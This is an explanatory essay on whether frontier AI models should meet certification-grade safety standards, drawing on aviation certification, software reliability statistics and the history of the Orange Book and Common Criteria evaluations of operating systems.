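# Should General-Purpose AI Have to Meet Certification-Grade Safety Standards?

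## What is certification-grade assurance, and who asks it of AI?

Certification-grade assurance is the strength of evidence that authorities demand for products whose failure could kill many people, such as airliners and nuclear reactors. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments should treat the most capable AI models like airplanes. He wrote that the models should go through technical testing and auditing, and that a government should be able to block or reverse the release of one that falls short. A year earlier, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, had compared AI to electricity and the internet. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe it as a general-purpose technology that people can keep under control without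 drastic policy interventions.

The two precedents differ greatly in what they require before a product is used. An airline cannot fly passengers in a new type of airliner until the aviation authority has approved the design, whereas, by the usual account, nobody had to prove an operating system or a web browser safe before releasing it.

### The basic terms

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system is acceptably safe. Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a product meets a set standard, and the law usually requires it before the product can be used. Either can exist without the other. Engineers may have excellent grounds for trusting a system that no authority has examined, and an authority may certify a product on grounds that later prove weak.

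In a safety case, developers argue step by step, from evidence, that their system is safe enough for a particular use. Much of the evidence comes from hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm in the setting where it operates. "Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in most writing about AI. Engineers of critical systems use it to mean protecting the surroundings from the system, and use "security" to mean protecting the system from its surroundings, including attackers.

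General-purpose AI means an AI model that can do many kinds of tasks and that companies build into many products. Frontier AI means the most capable of these models at a given time. A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, such as electricity or computing. Everyone in the dispute agrees that frontier models are general-purpose AI, but they disagree about whether the way society treated electricity and computing is a safe guide to what AI needs.

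### How a flight system wins approval

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International have worked on the assurance of critical software for decades and were among the first to propose structured safety cases. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), their paper, reduces the traditional process to eight steps. One example, simple enough to follow from start to finish, is an autopilot mode that holds an airplane at a constant altitude.

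1. The engineers describe the environment. For an autopilot this covers the airplane and its aerodynamics, the weather, the sensors and how often each of them fails, the other systems on board, and the people who will deal with it. Those people are trained pilots. Engineers do not design many critical systems for the untrained public.

2. They write the system requirements, which state what effect the system must have on its environment. In altitude-hold mode, the autopilot must keep the airplane within a certain range of the chosen altitude. How it does so is a matter for later.

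3. They carry out the hazard analysis, looking for circumstances in which the environment and the requirements together could lead to harm. An airplane that pitches nose-down without a command is one such hazard. A faulty altitude sensor could produce it: if the sensor reads too high, an autopilot that trusts the reading will descend to correct an error that does not exist.

4. They write safety requirements. These constrain what the system may do and set acceptable failure rates. For the gravest failures in civil aviation, engineers must not expect a single occurrence in the combined lifetime of all aircraft of the type. The safety requirements also call for defence in depth, so that no single fault can bring about a catastrophe. One bad altitude sensor must not be enough to fly the airplane into the ground.

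5. They validate the requirements, checking that the safety requirements eliminate or reduce every hazard on the list. Remedies can create hazards of their own. A fire suppression system in the electronics bay can itself fail, and a second altitude sensor raises the question of what the autopilot should do when the two disagree. The engineers go round this loop until no new hazards turn up.

6. They write the system specification, which describes how the system is to work: which sensors the autopilot reads, how it compares them, how sharply it may move the nose. Anyone who notices a new danger at this stage reports it to the systems engineers, who may add a hazard and reopen step 5.

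7. They build the system and verify that the specification and the finished product satisfy the safety requirements. Verification can happen before use, through testing, code review or mathematical proof, or during operation, through a monitor that checks the system's behaviour as it runs. The more critical the requirement, the more independent the checkers must be of the builders.

8. They assemble the safety case (Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the broader term "assurance case"), which argues that the work in the first seven steps justifies the overall claim of safety. Other people can then challenge the argument, and an authority can use it to decide whether the airplane may enter commercial service.

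According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because verification (step 7) failed, even though the industry's methods are quite elementary and involve very little mathematical proof. They trace all modern aircraft failures to step 5, often with weaknesses in the four steps before it or in the organisations involved. That is too broad if taken literally, since crews and maintenance shops also cause accidents, but as a claim about flight systems it fits the best-known recent case, the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The airplane's MCAS software could push the nose down based on readings from a single angle-of-attack sensor, and its developers had not dealt with the likelihood and the dangers of a fault in that sensor. Better testing of the code against its specification would not have helped, because the problem was in the specification.

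Testing an AI model before release mostly falls under step 7. Bloomfield and Rushby examined corporate and national AI safety frameworks in 2024 and found weak forms of checking, such as red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but little evidence of the earlier steps. They concede that those steps are hard to carry out when nobody knows how a model will eventually be used.

### What the FAA certifies

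Amodei's model for an AI regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that approves aircraft designs. The FAA certifies a narrower range of things than the comparison suggests. It issues type certificates, its approvals of a design, for "products", which the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) defines as aircraft, aircraft engines and propellers. The eCFR classes materials, parts, components, processes and appliances as "articles".

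Under the eCFR's rules, a manufacturer applying for a type certificate must show that its design meets every applicable requirement, explain to the FAA how it has shown this, and certify that it has complied. The FAA then examines the design and makes its own finding. If a design misses an airworthiness provision, the agency may accept other features that give an equivalent level of safety. For an aircraft, the FAA must also find that no feature makes it unsafe for its category, so meeting each written rule may not be enough. If a design is so novel that the existing rules do not fit it, the FAA writes special conditions for that product rather than waiting for a complete standard.

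Software has no type certificate of its own. The FAA's page *Aircraft Certification Software and Airborne Electronic Hardware* says the agency is interested in software, for systems such as autopilots and engine controls, that affects the aircraft, engine or propeller. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance on the main safety rule for airliner systems, applies that rule to equipment "as installed on the airplane". A manufacturer can get separate approval for an article, for instance under a technical standard order, which sets minimum performance for a kind of part. The FAA's *Order 8110.49A* covers software under those approvals as well as under type certificates. But approval of a part does not establish that a particular airplane is safe with the part in it. For example, altitude-hold code that works well in one airplane needs to be reassessed for another with different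 sensors and aerodynamics.

An FAA for AI that copied the original faithfully would certify the medical device or trading system that contains a model, and would examine the model only as a component. That is closer to the position of Narayanan and Kapoor than to that of Amodei, who would test the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that society "can and must regulate" highly consequential uses of AI as they arise, and they cite the Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices as an existing example. The essays they list in *At a glance* include one titled "AI safety is not a model property". Amodei's best answer is that a chatbot or coding agent sold directly to the public by its developer is already a finished product, and that someone who wants help with a cyberattack does not need another company to build anything around it.

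### Three demands in one word

People who call for certification are usually asking for three things at once, and each needs its own justification.

The first is a failure target, the highest rate or probability of a given harm that the standard allows. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Showing that a system meets such a target is a separate and difficult problem for engineers.

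A target is of little use unless assessors are confident that the system meets it. Suppose two manufacturers each submit an altitude-hold system with the same one-in-a-billion target. If the assessors are 95% confident that the first system meets it and 60% confident that the second does, they expect to be wrong in about one in twenty judgments like the first and two in five like the second. The first system therefore has a stronger case for flying, even though the targets are the same. Engineers reach the target figure through reliability analysis, while confidence that the system meets it depends on expert judgment about the quality of the evidence.

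The third demand is a release gate, a rule that nobody may use the product until someone with authority accepts the evidence. The FAA's type certificate is an example.

Certification-grade assurance requires a much lower failure rate, and much greater confidence, than everyday assurance does. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast the cut-down assessment that suits a home fridge with the full case that a safety-critical system needs. The two differ by orders of magnitude in both respects. In their view, a developer cannot close that gap by trying harder with everyday methods, and critical systems need different methods of development and justification.

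A regime can make any one of these demands without the other two. Levels of tolerable risk, for example, set only a target. A tolerable risk is one that a society accepts in return for a benefit, so long as someone keeps it under control. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* explains how Britain's Health and Safety Executive decides which risks are tolerable, but most British employers start operating without first proving to anyone that they meet such a level. The levels also vary with public feeling. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a judgment that deaths from autonomous vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than deaths in accidents that a human driver initiates.

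Transparency laws for AI require developers to disclose evidence about safety, but they do not require anyone to accept that evidence before a model is released. Amodei explains that Anthropic supported such laws in 2025, including California's SB 53, on the principle that developers should disclose their safety procedures and the tests they run, and report critical incidents. Outsiders learn more about a model this way, but without a common failure target they can judge only the claims each developer chose to make.

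The US government has restricted access to AI models without a settled standard that developers could have met in advance. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, fears about cyberattacks led the Trump administration to intervene twice to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios fairly calls this improvised regulation. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that the company decided in November to pause the general release of new advanced models. This is a weaker check still, because Anthropic imposed the pause itself and can lift it.

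Even aviation regulators do not always require all three. The FAA's guidance exempts certain failures of evacuation slides and emergency lighting from the probability requirements that apply to other systems, because evacuations vary too much to calculate how likely a given failure is. The FAA instead requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability. The manufacturer cannot pass the gate without that evidence, but it does not have to meet an overall failure probability. This counts against the argument that AI cannot face a gate until someone can calculate its failure rate.

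### Who is asking, and for which of the three

By mid-July 2026, the heads of three leading AI companies had each published a plan for outside scrutiny of frontier models before release, and Axios compared the three. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block releases from the start. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers something like FINRA, the body through which American brokerages regulate themselves under federal oversight. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of market access. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposes an international forum under US leadership, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify companies and countries.

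All three plans focus mainly on who controls the gate and how soon it becomes compulsory, and give much less attention to the other two demands. Amodei's essay calls for "high standards of safety" but gives no failure rate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal specifies its structural elements far more fully than its thresholds, its methods of measurement or the institutions that would do the assessing. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a later Anthropic draft would have the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Those numbers set the size of the harm but not how probable it may be, which a failure target must also specify.

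Opponents also focus on the requirement for approval before release. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, dismissed the proposed regulator as "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval while China faced no such constraint. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replied with a favourite line of the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to licensing and would rather invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they list transparency and auditing requirements among the points on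 which they and their critics agree, and they think voluntary evaluations before release could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare.

The two camps are closer on evidence than their comparisons to airplanes and electricity suggest. They disagree most about whether anyone should have the power to refuse approval. Amodei has meanwhile moved beyond the aviation model. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines legislation that keeps testing and auditing, and adds limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves and on the pace of frontier development as a whole. The FAA decides whether an airplane may fly, but it does not limit how fast manufacturers design the next one.

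## How do engineers show that a failure is extremely unlikely?

The usual target for the most serious failures of an airliner's systems is one per billion flight hours. Engineers can calculate whether a pair of sensors meets this target because they know from long experience how often sensors break. Testing cannot show that software meets it, and aviation authorities do not ask manufacturers to try. They judge software mainly by how carefully its makers specified, built and checked it. A regulator that applied the target to AI would therefore be using a number that aviation does not measure its own software against.

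### Where one in a billion comes from

The one-in-a-billion figure dates from Concorde, the supersonic airliner of the 1960s. By the FAA's account, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the design of airplane systems caused a tenth of them. They reasoned that systems should cause a severe accident no more than once in ten million hours. Checking that total would have meant analysing every hazard on the airplane together, which they found impractical. So they assumed that an airplane had at most 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them, which limited each to one in a billion flight hours. European regulators wrote in an older version of their guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, that they had assumed the number 100 "arbitrarily".

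The target therefore applies to one failure condition at a time, such as an uncommanded dive, and not to the airplane as a whole. The FAA does not treat it as a goal for accident rates. The agency's rule requires catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable", and the number is only a guideline for applying that phrase. A calculation that meets the number is not enough if experience suggests the failure can happen. The ban on single points of failure applies separately, with very narrow exceptions.

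In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), software reliability specialists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini estimated that, under this target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They thought the target reasonable because each airplane has many critical systems.

For hardware, engineers get such numbers by multiplying probabilities. Suppose each of two altitude sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate a manufacturer can learn from a few hundred units in a few years. If the failures are independent, the chance that both sensors fail in the same hour is 1 in 100,000 times 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 10 billion. But ice or a careless mechanic could disable both sensors at once, so the FAA expects a separate search for common causes.

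### The rule of three

Without such a calculation, engineers could try to show the rate directly, by running the system and waiting. Let λ be the true failure rate per hour, and assume it stays constant. The probability of seeing no failure in T hours is then

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5% and solve for λ:

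λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/T per hour, the chance of running T hours without a failure would be less than 5%. Statisticians call 3/T a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and they call this shortcut for calculating it the rule of three.

To bring the bound down to one in a billion per hour, T must be 3 billion hours. One machine would need to run for about 342,000 years without failure, and a thousand machines running at once would need 342 years. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/T, so the test would have to be more than 50% longer to reach the same bound.

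### Why software offers no shortcut

NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined the ways round this problem in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software does not wear out; its faults are present from the first day and cause failures only when certain inputs trigger them. Those inputs arrive unpredictably, so failures look random from outside and the same mathematics applies. They calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, a tester running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

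One possible shortcut is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, then extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. The trend flattens because programmers first find the bugs that cause frequent failures. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that increasing testing time twelvefold raised the average time between failures less than fourfold.

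Engineers can also try using redundancy in software, as they do with sensors. Three teams write separate versions of the same program, and the system acts on the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the versions fail independently, a system that runs once a second will fail about once in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli showed that without independence the rate could be as bad as once in 100 hours. Independence is a poor assumption because programmers often make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To measure how often reliable versions fail together, engineers would have to wait for failures as rare as the ones they are trying to rule out.

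Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives inputs rarely and a computer can check each one quickly, testers can run centuries' worth of inputs in a short trial. A program that handled one input a month and took a tenth of a second to test on each would need only 16 days of testing. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so the exception does not help aviation.

### What prior belief adds

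Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine those prior beliefs with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini began with an observer who has no useful prior information. After T hours without failure, this observer should give the system a probability of T / (T + t) of surviving another t hours. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand, but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million.

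An observer can reach a much stronger conclusion, but only by starting close to it. Littlewood and Strigini asked how confident someone must be beforehand for a failure-free test of a thousand hours to leave them with even odds that the system will survive a million. In their example, the observer must already put the chance of surviving a million hours at 46%. The test raises that figure by four percentage points, so nearly all the confidence comes from what the observer believed before it.

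A simple design or a long line of successful products can justify a strong prior belief in a system's reliability. The developer's track record is weaker evidence than one might expect. If a method has produced n adequate systems in n attempts, and the assessor knows nothing else, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the chance that the next one fails is still one in twelve.

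Measuring reliability can still be useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, showed that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and warned that those who merely follow a standard in such a case may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their own argument after two decades and objected to readers who had taken a fixed numerical limit from it. The lowest failure rate that assessors can demonstrate depends on the system, the testing budget and the confidence they need. They can often demonstrate ordinary failure rates, but each tenfold reduction is harder to show.

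### What certifiers rely on instead

The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, so it lets manufacturers rely on development assurance. This means using disciplined methods to prevent and catch mistakes, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. For software, the usual standard is DO-178C, from the American standards body RTCA. Its five levels determine which objectives the developer must show it has met, such as tracing every requirement to the code that implements it. Some objectives require "independence", which means that someone other than the author must do the checking.

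| Worst effect of a failure | FAA's guideline limit per flight hour | DO-178C level | Objectives (with independence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the airplane | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 (30) |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 (18) |
| Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 (5) |
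| Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 (2) |
| No effect on safety | None | E | 0 |

Testing also becomes stricter as the level rises. For example, a line of autopilot code might lower the nose if the airplane is too high and its two altitude sensors agree. At level C, the tests must run the line at least once. At level B, they must produce both outcomes, lowering the nose and leaving it alone. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes three tests, one with both conditions true and two with only one true, a different one each time.

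DO-178C does not translate level A into a failure rate, and it offers no method for predicting reliability from measures of the development process. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its drafters' explanation that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The limits and levels in the table apply in parallel, so a more serious failure requires both a lower calculated probability from the hardware and more careful work on the software.

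Certifiers also draw on other evidence. Engineers can explain why each part of the design behaves as it does, and reviewers can check that explanation. Redundant equipment limits the effect of any one fault. For a familiar kind of system, a manufacturer can point to years of service on other airplanes. If a system is too new to have such a history, the FAA expects extra safety margins, which the manufacturer may relax once service data justify it.

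Designers can also avoid relying on software to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite 1991 draft guidance from British nuclear inspectors that did not allow anyone to assume safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to have separate safety mechanisms as well.

### How much the record proves

Littlewood and Strigini interpreted DO-178 to mean that the authorities require a very low probability of failure, accept that nobody can prove it, and settle for "some other, insufficient method of certification". Careful work makes faults less likely, but no one can infer a failure rate of one in a billion from a list of completed objectives. In 2011 they added that the profession had collected little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices help.

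The best reply is that the airplanes have flown safely. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that investigators have attributed no commercial crash to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise find that modern aircraft accidents trace to faulty requirements, not faulty verification.

By the rule of three, a record of a billion flight hours without a crash of this kind would put an upper bound of three per billion hours on the rate for all the software on an airplane combined. That is far better than any test before service could achieve. But the bound is an average over designs that have already flown, and it applies to a new design only if engineers build it in much the same way for much the same job.

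Littlewood and Strigini's later paper gives a better defence of process rules than their critics usually offer. They argue that using methods that aim to remove every bug is evidence for the "probability of perfection", the chance that the software has no relevant fault at all. If assessors are justifiably 99% sure that a program contains no fault that could cause a particular disaster, the chance that the program ever causes that disaster is at most 1%, however long the fleet flies. By comparison, a failure rate of one in a billion per hour implies a 10% chance for a large fleet. But it is difficult to justify the 99%. In 2011, users of IEC 61508, a widely used industrial safety standard, still could not agree on what following it entitled them to claim.

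The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people, show how such a requirement can fail. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of the MCAS software in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. The ban on single points of failure covers only catastrophic conditions, so the classification allowed a design that depended on one sensor.

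Strigini (2025) writes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that costly analyses that find accidents sufficiently improbable "are so often wrong". After the crashes, Congress instructed the FAA to emphasise documenting failure modes and pilots' response times. In its current guidance, the FAA tells manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a warning. It does not ask for a probability of crew error, because it considers such estimates infeasible.

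### The same arithmetic for an AI model

For an AI model, the natural unit is a session (one conversation or task) rather than a flight hour. Suppose a developer runs 100 million sessions that are representative of real use and finds no case of a particular harm. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of that harm is 3 per 100 million sessions. If the public runs a billion sessions a day, a rate within that bound could still produce up to 30 harmful events a day.

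Thirty failures a day is an upper bound, and the true number may be zero. Whether that bound is acceptable depends on the harm. Thirty pieces of bad tax advice a day would be a nuisance, but thirty usable designs for a biological weapon would be a catastrophe. To lower the bound to one failure a year, the developer would need about 1.1 trillion sessions without a failure, which is three years of the model's entire traffic.

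Model developers have one advantage over aircraft makers. They can run huge numbers of sessions in parallel, much as in Butler and Finelli's exception. The hard part is then judging the results. Littlewood and Strigini had noticed the same change in ordinary software by 2011. Faster computers had made very long tests practical, and the doubt was now about the equipment that ran the tests and decided which outputs were correct. If an automated grader misses half of the harmful sessions, the bound in the example doubles to 60 events a day. If the harm appears only weeks later, as with a subtle flaw in code that a model wrote, the grader may miss nearly all of it.

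Even with a perfect grader, the bound is unreliable if future use differs from the test. For example, a certain way of phrasing requests might draw out the harm once in every 1,000 attempts. If only one session in a billion uses that phrasing at the time of the test, 100 million test sessions will probably include none. If someone then publishes the phrasing and one session in 10,000 uses it, the overall rate becomes 1 in 10 million, or 100 events a day at a billion sessions a day. That is more than three times the bound, although the model has not changed and the developer made no error in the calculation.

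People who want a model's help with a crime look for phrasings that work, whereas the weather an autopilot faces does not adapt to its weaknesses. Even a random sample of last month's use is therefore weak evidence of what those people will find next month. Updates also make past evidence less reliable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can reduce a program's reliability by any amount, so evidence from the old version does not automatically apply to the new one.

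Aviation engineers use their understanding of the design to establish what testing can't. Nobody yet understands a large model in that way, and Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that testing it from outside gives "very low confidence". They would add a guard, a simpler component that checks the system's behaviour as it runs and that engineers can assure to a high standard. A guard works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it. An autopilot's guard can compare the airplane's height with a limit, but a chatbot's guard would have to recognise dangerous advice on any subject, which may take a model about as complex as the one it guards.

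### A proposal to certify AI by statistics

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, think statistics can do more. They propose that a public authority first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it must hold. The developer would then use two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to compute an upper bound on the failure rate without examining the model's internals. The model would be certified only if that bound was no higher than the acceptable probability.

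Their example is a car's emergency braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians. The tester takes an image that the system classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, with glare, scratches or noise. For each copy, RoMA records the system's confidence score for its leading wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer's score would cross a danger threshold. gRoMA repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

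The best part of the proposal is that it separates the political work of deciding how much risk to accept from the technical work of checking whether a product meets that limit. Setting the target publicly in advance would stop developers from choosing a standard after seeing their results. It would also provide the failure target missing from the AI companies' own plans.

The statistics are much weaker at the target Levy and Perl choose for the braking system, which is aviation's one in a billion per hour. On a bell curve, one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the middle, but a thousand altered images show the curve's shape only to about three standard deviations. Beyond that, RoMA assumes that the curve continues as expected, so Butler and Finelli's warning about extrapolating from feasible tests applies. In one check on text with typing errors, RoMA estimated a model's robustness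 at 94.44% when the exact figure was 94.61%. That gap is small for everyday purposes, but it is 1.7 million times one in a billion.

Levy and Perl note that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples they need to keep sampling error within a given margin. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, they would need about 2.3 billion billion images, which would take more than 70,000 years to test at a million images a second. The target is also a rate per hour, whereas the test measures errors per image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so if one misread image could cause an accident, the limit for each image would have to be 36,000 times stricter. The case study describes the procedure but reports no measured failure rate.

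Levy and Perl also acknowledge that the bell-curve assumption often fails for language models when the altered inputs contain typing errors, and that the certificate does not cover deliberate attacks and lapses if real use moves outside the range the authority set. They suggest narrowing that range until the bell-curve assumption holds, which is reasonable for a braking camera but would exclude much of what people do with a general-purpose model.

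The two-stage scheme would work better with a modest target and a simpler test. If an authority decided that a model answering questions for one pharmacy chain could give a harmful answer at most once in 10,000 sessions, 30,000 representative sessions without a harmful answer would show with 95% confidence that the model met the target. The calculation doesn't assume a bell curve, and another laboratory could repeat the test.

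## Were operating systems and the internet really never certified?

Operating systems and the internet mostly did spread without official approval, at least in the versions on general sale. But the US government evaluated commercial operating systems, including Windows, for about 15 years, and aviation authorities require evidence about the operating systems used in airplanes. Steam boilers and electrical equipment also spread freely at first, until explosions and fires led to inspection.

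### The Orange Book

In August 1983 the Pentagon published the DoD Computer Security Center's *Department of Defense Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover. It gave buyers a scale for comparing the security controls of computer systems, from D (minimal protection) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system made each user log in separately, let users decide who could read their files, and kept a record of what everyone did. B1 added labels such as Secret and Top Secret that ordinary users could not override. For A1, the developer also had to verify the design by formal mathematical methods. The criteria covered only security, so evaluators did not assess whether a crash could hurt anyone.

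*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces the scheme to the armed forces' wish to let people with different security clearances share a computer. In 1972 an expert panel working for the Air Force estimated that the lack of such computers cost $100 million a year. No public disaster prompted the Orange Book, which appeared five years before the first worm to disrupt the internet.

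Evaluation worked as a condition of purchase. A 1987 policy, promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. After that, Lipner writes, a government customer could hardly buy a commercial operating system that had not gone through a C2 evaluation. Banks, hospitals and households could still buy systems that had not been evaluated.

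Lipner counts 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeat versions and a few databases and network components. Sixty were at C2 or B1, and only 15 were at B2 or above. The Pentagon had expected vendors to start at C2 and move up to higher levels, but few customers wanted the stricter products. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security evaluation in 1990 because the market was too small.

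Even the lower ratings took effort to earn. An early draft of the Orange Book named IBM's RACF security software as an example of C2, but in 1984 RACF received only C1. People at the time said this was because it did not prevent data from deleted files from appearing in new ones. Evaluators also insisted on design documents that the Orange Book barely required at C2. Vendors hired contractors to write documents that satisfied the evaluators, but the programmers did not work from them.

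### What Windows NT's rating covered

By August 1995, Windows NT 3.5 with its third service pack had a C2 rating. Microsoft called it the first mainstream operating system with a graphical interface to complete the evaluation. The rating covered only the base operating system. Evaluators were still examining the networking component, according to *C2 Security*, a Microsoft documentation page.

In September 1995, *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure*, an article in the trade newspaper GCN, reported security weaknesses in Windows NT. GCN asked the chief information officer of the Defense Information Systems Agency, who had approved NT installations, about one of these weaknesses. She replied that she looked to the National Security Agency (NSA), which had "just certified Windows NT as a C2 system". The NSA told GCN that no system could receive a C2 rating unless its software and hardware prevented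 unauthorised people from starting the computer with a floppy disk. Someone who starts a computer that way may bypass the installed operating system and its controls, so an office running NT on an ordinary PC did not necessarily have C2 security.

The word "certified" caused much of the confusion. Microsoft told customers in *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT* that "no operating system is ever C2 certified". The government evaluated the product, and each site then had to certify its own installation, including the hardware and the surroundings. Similarly, the FAA approves an airplane rather than its software alone.

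NT 4.0 went on sale in 1996 and got its C2 rating in December 1999, two weeks before Microsoft finished the next version, Windows 2000. Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* reports that this evaluation did include networking. According to Microsoft's *Windows NT 4.0 and C2*, the rating covered NT 4.0 with Service Pack 6a and one additional patch, on four models of Compaq server in six configurations. A customer who installed the next security patch was running software the evaluators had not examined. A month after the rating, the government withdrew the DoD Computer Security Center's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985), the whole series of standards to which the Orange Book belonged.

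Lipner concludes that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others", based on the flaws that independent researchers began publishing in commercial products in the late 1990s. This is an insider's judgment, since Lipner reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later ran Microsoft's programme for secure software development, but nobody ran a controlled comparison. It also provides little evidence about the strictest classes, because so few people used those products. Lipner thinks the scheme probably helped make separate logins, file permissions and audit records common, although vendors might have added them anyway.

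### Certificates for Windows after 2000

The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book and its European counterpart. A certificate traditionally carried an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7, which indicated how thoroughly evaluators checked the product. A separate document lists the security claims they checked. A thorough check of modest claims earned a high level, so buyers who looked only at the number could easily misread it.

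Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in October 2002. The evaluators used requirements designed for a well-managed office with non-hostile users, where the main danger is a casual or accidental breach. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Nobody had tested Windows 2000 against a determined attacker with internet access, so the certificate was not false, but most owners of the software faced such attackers.

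Microsoft, Apple and the main commercial Linux vendors all obtained Common Criteria certificates for their systems. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme gave up on broad evaluations of operating systems, saying the security benefit did not justify the cost. According to Lipner, evaluators would instead run tightly specified tests of particular features.

Some mainstream operating systems were certified, but this history only weakly supports certifying AI, because the certificates covered narrow claims, were often issued after the product went on sale, and did little visible good.

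### Airplanes, cars and medical devices

Evaluation has gone further where an operating system runs a dangerous machine. Airplanes use real-time operating systems, which guarantee that a task finishes by its deadline. Many also isolate programs from each other, so a crash in the cabin display cannot stop the altitude-hold software. Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B and Lynx's LynxOS-178 have both flown in aircraft, supported by evidence prepared to level A of the DO-178 software standard. Under its 2004 guidance on reusable software components, the FAA lets a supplier submit such evidence once and reuse it in several projects.

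INTEGRITY-178B also received a Common Criteria certificate at level 6, with some additions, in 2008. Its developers could reach that level because the core of the system is small and does few things. A desktop operating system has tens of millions of lines of code and must run almost any program on almost any hardware.

In the car industry, the pressure to certify software comes mainly from customers. ISO 26262, the industry's safety standard for electronics, has four levels of rigour, from A to D, with D the strictest. The German inspection company TÜV Rheinland has certified a version of the QNX operating system to level D. BlackBerry, which owns QNX, says its software is in more than 250 million vehicles. American law doesn't require such a certificate, because US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but a carmaker that buys a braking computer wants safety evidence it can show in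 court.

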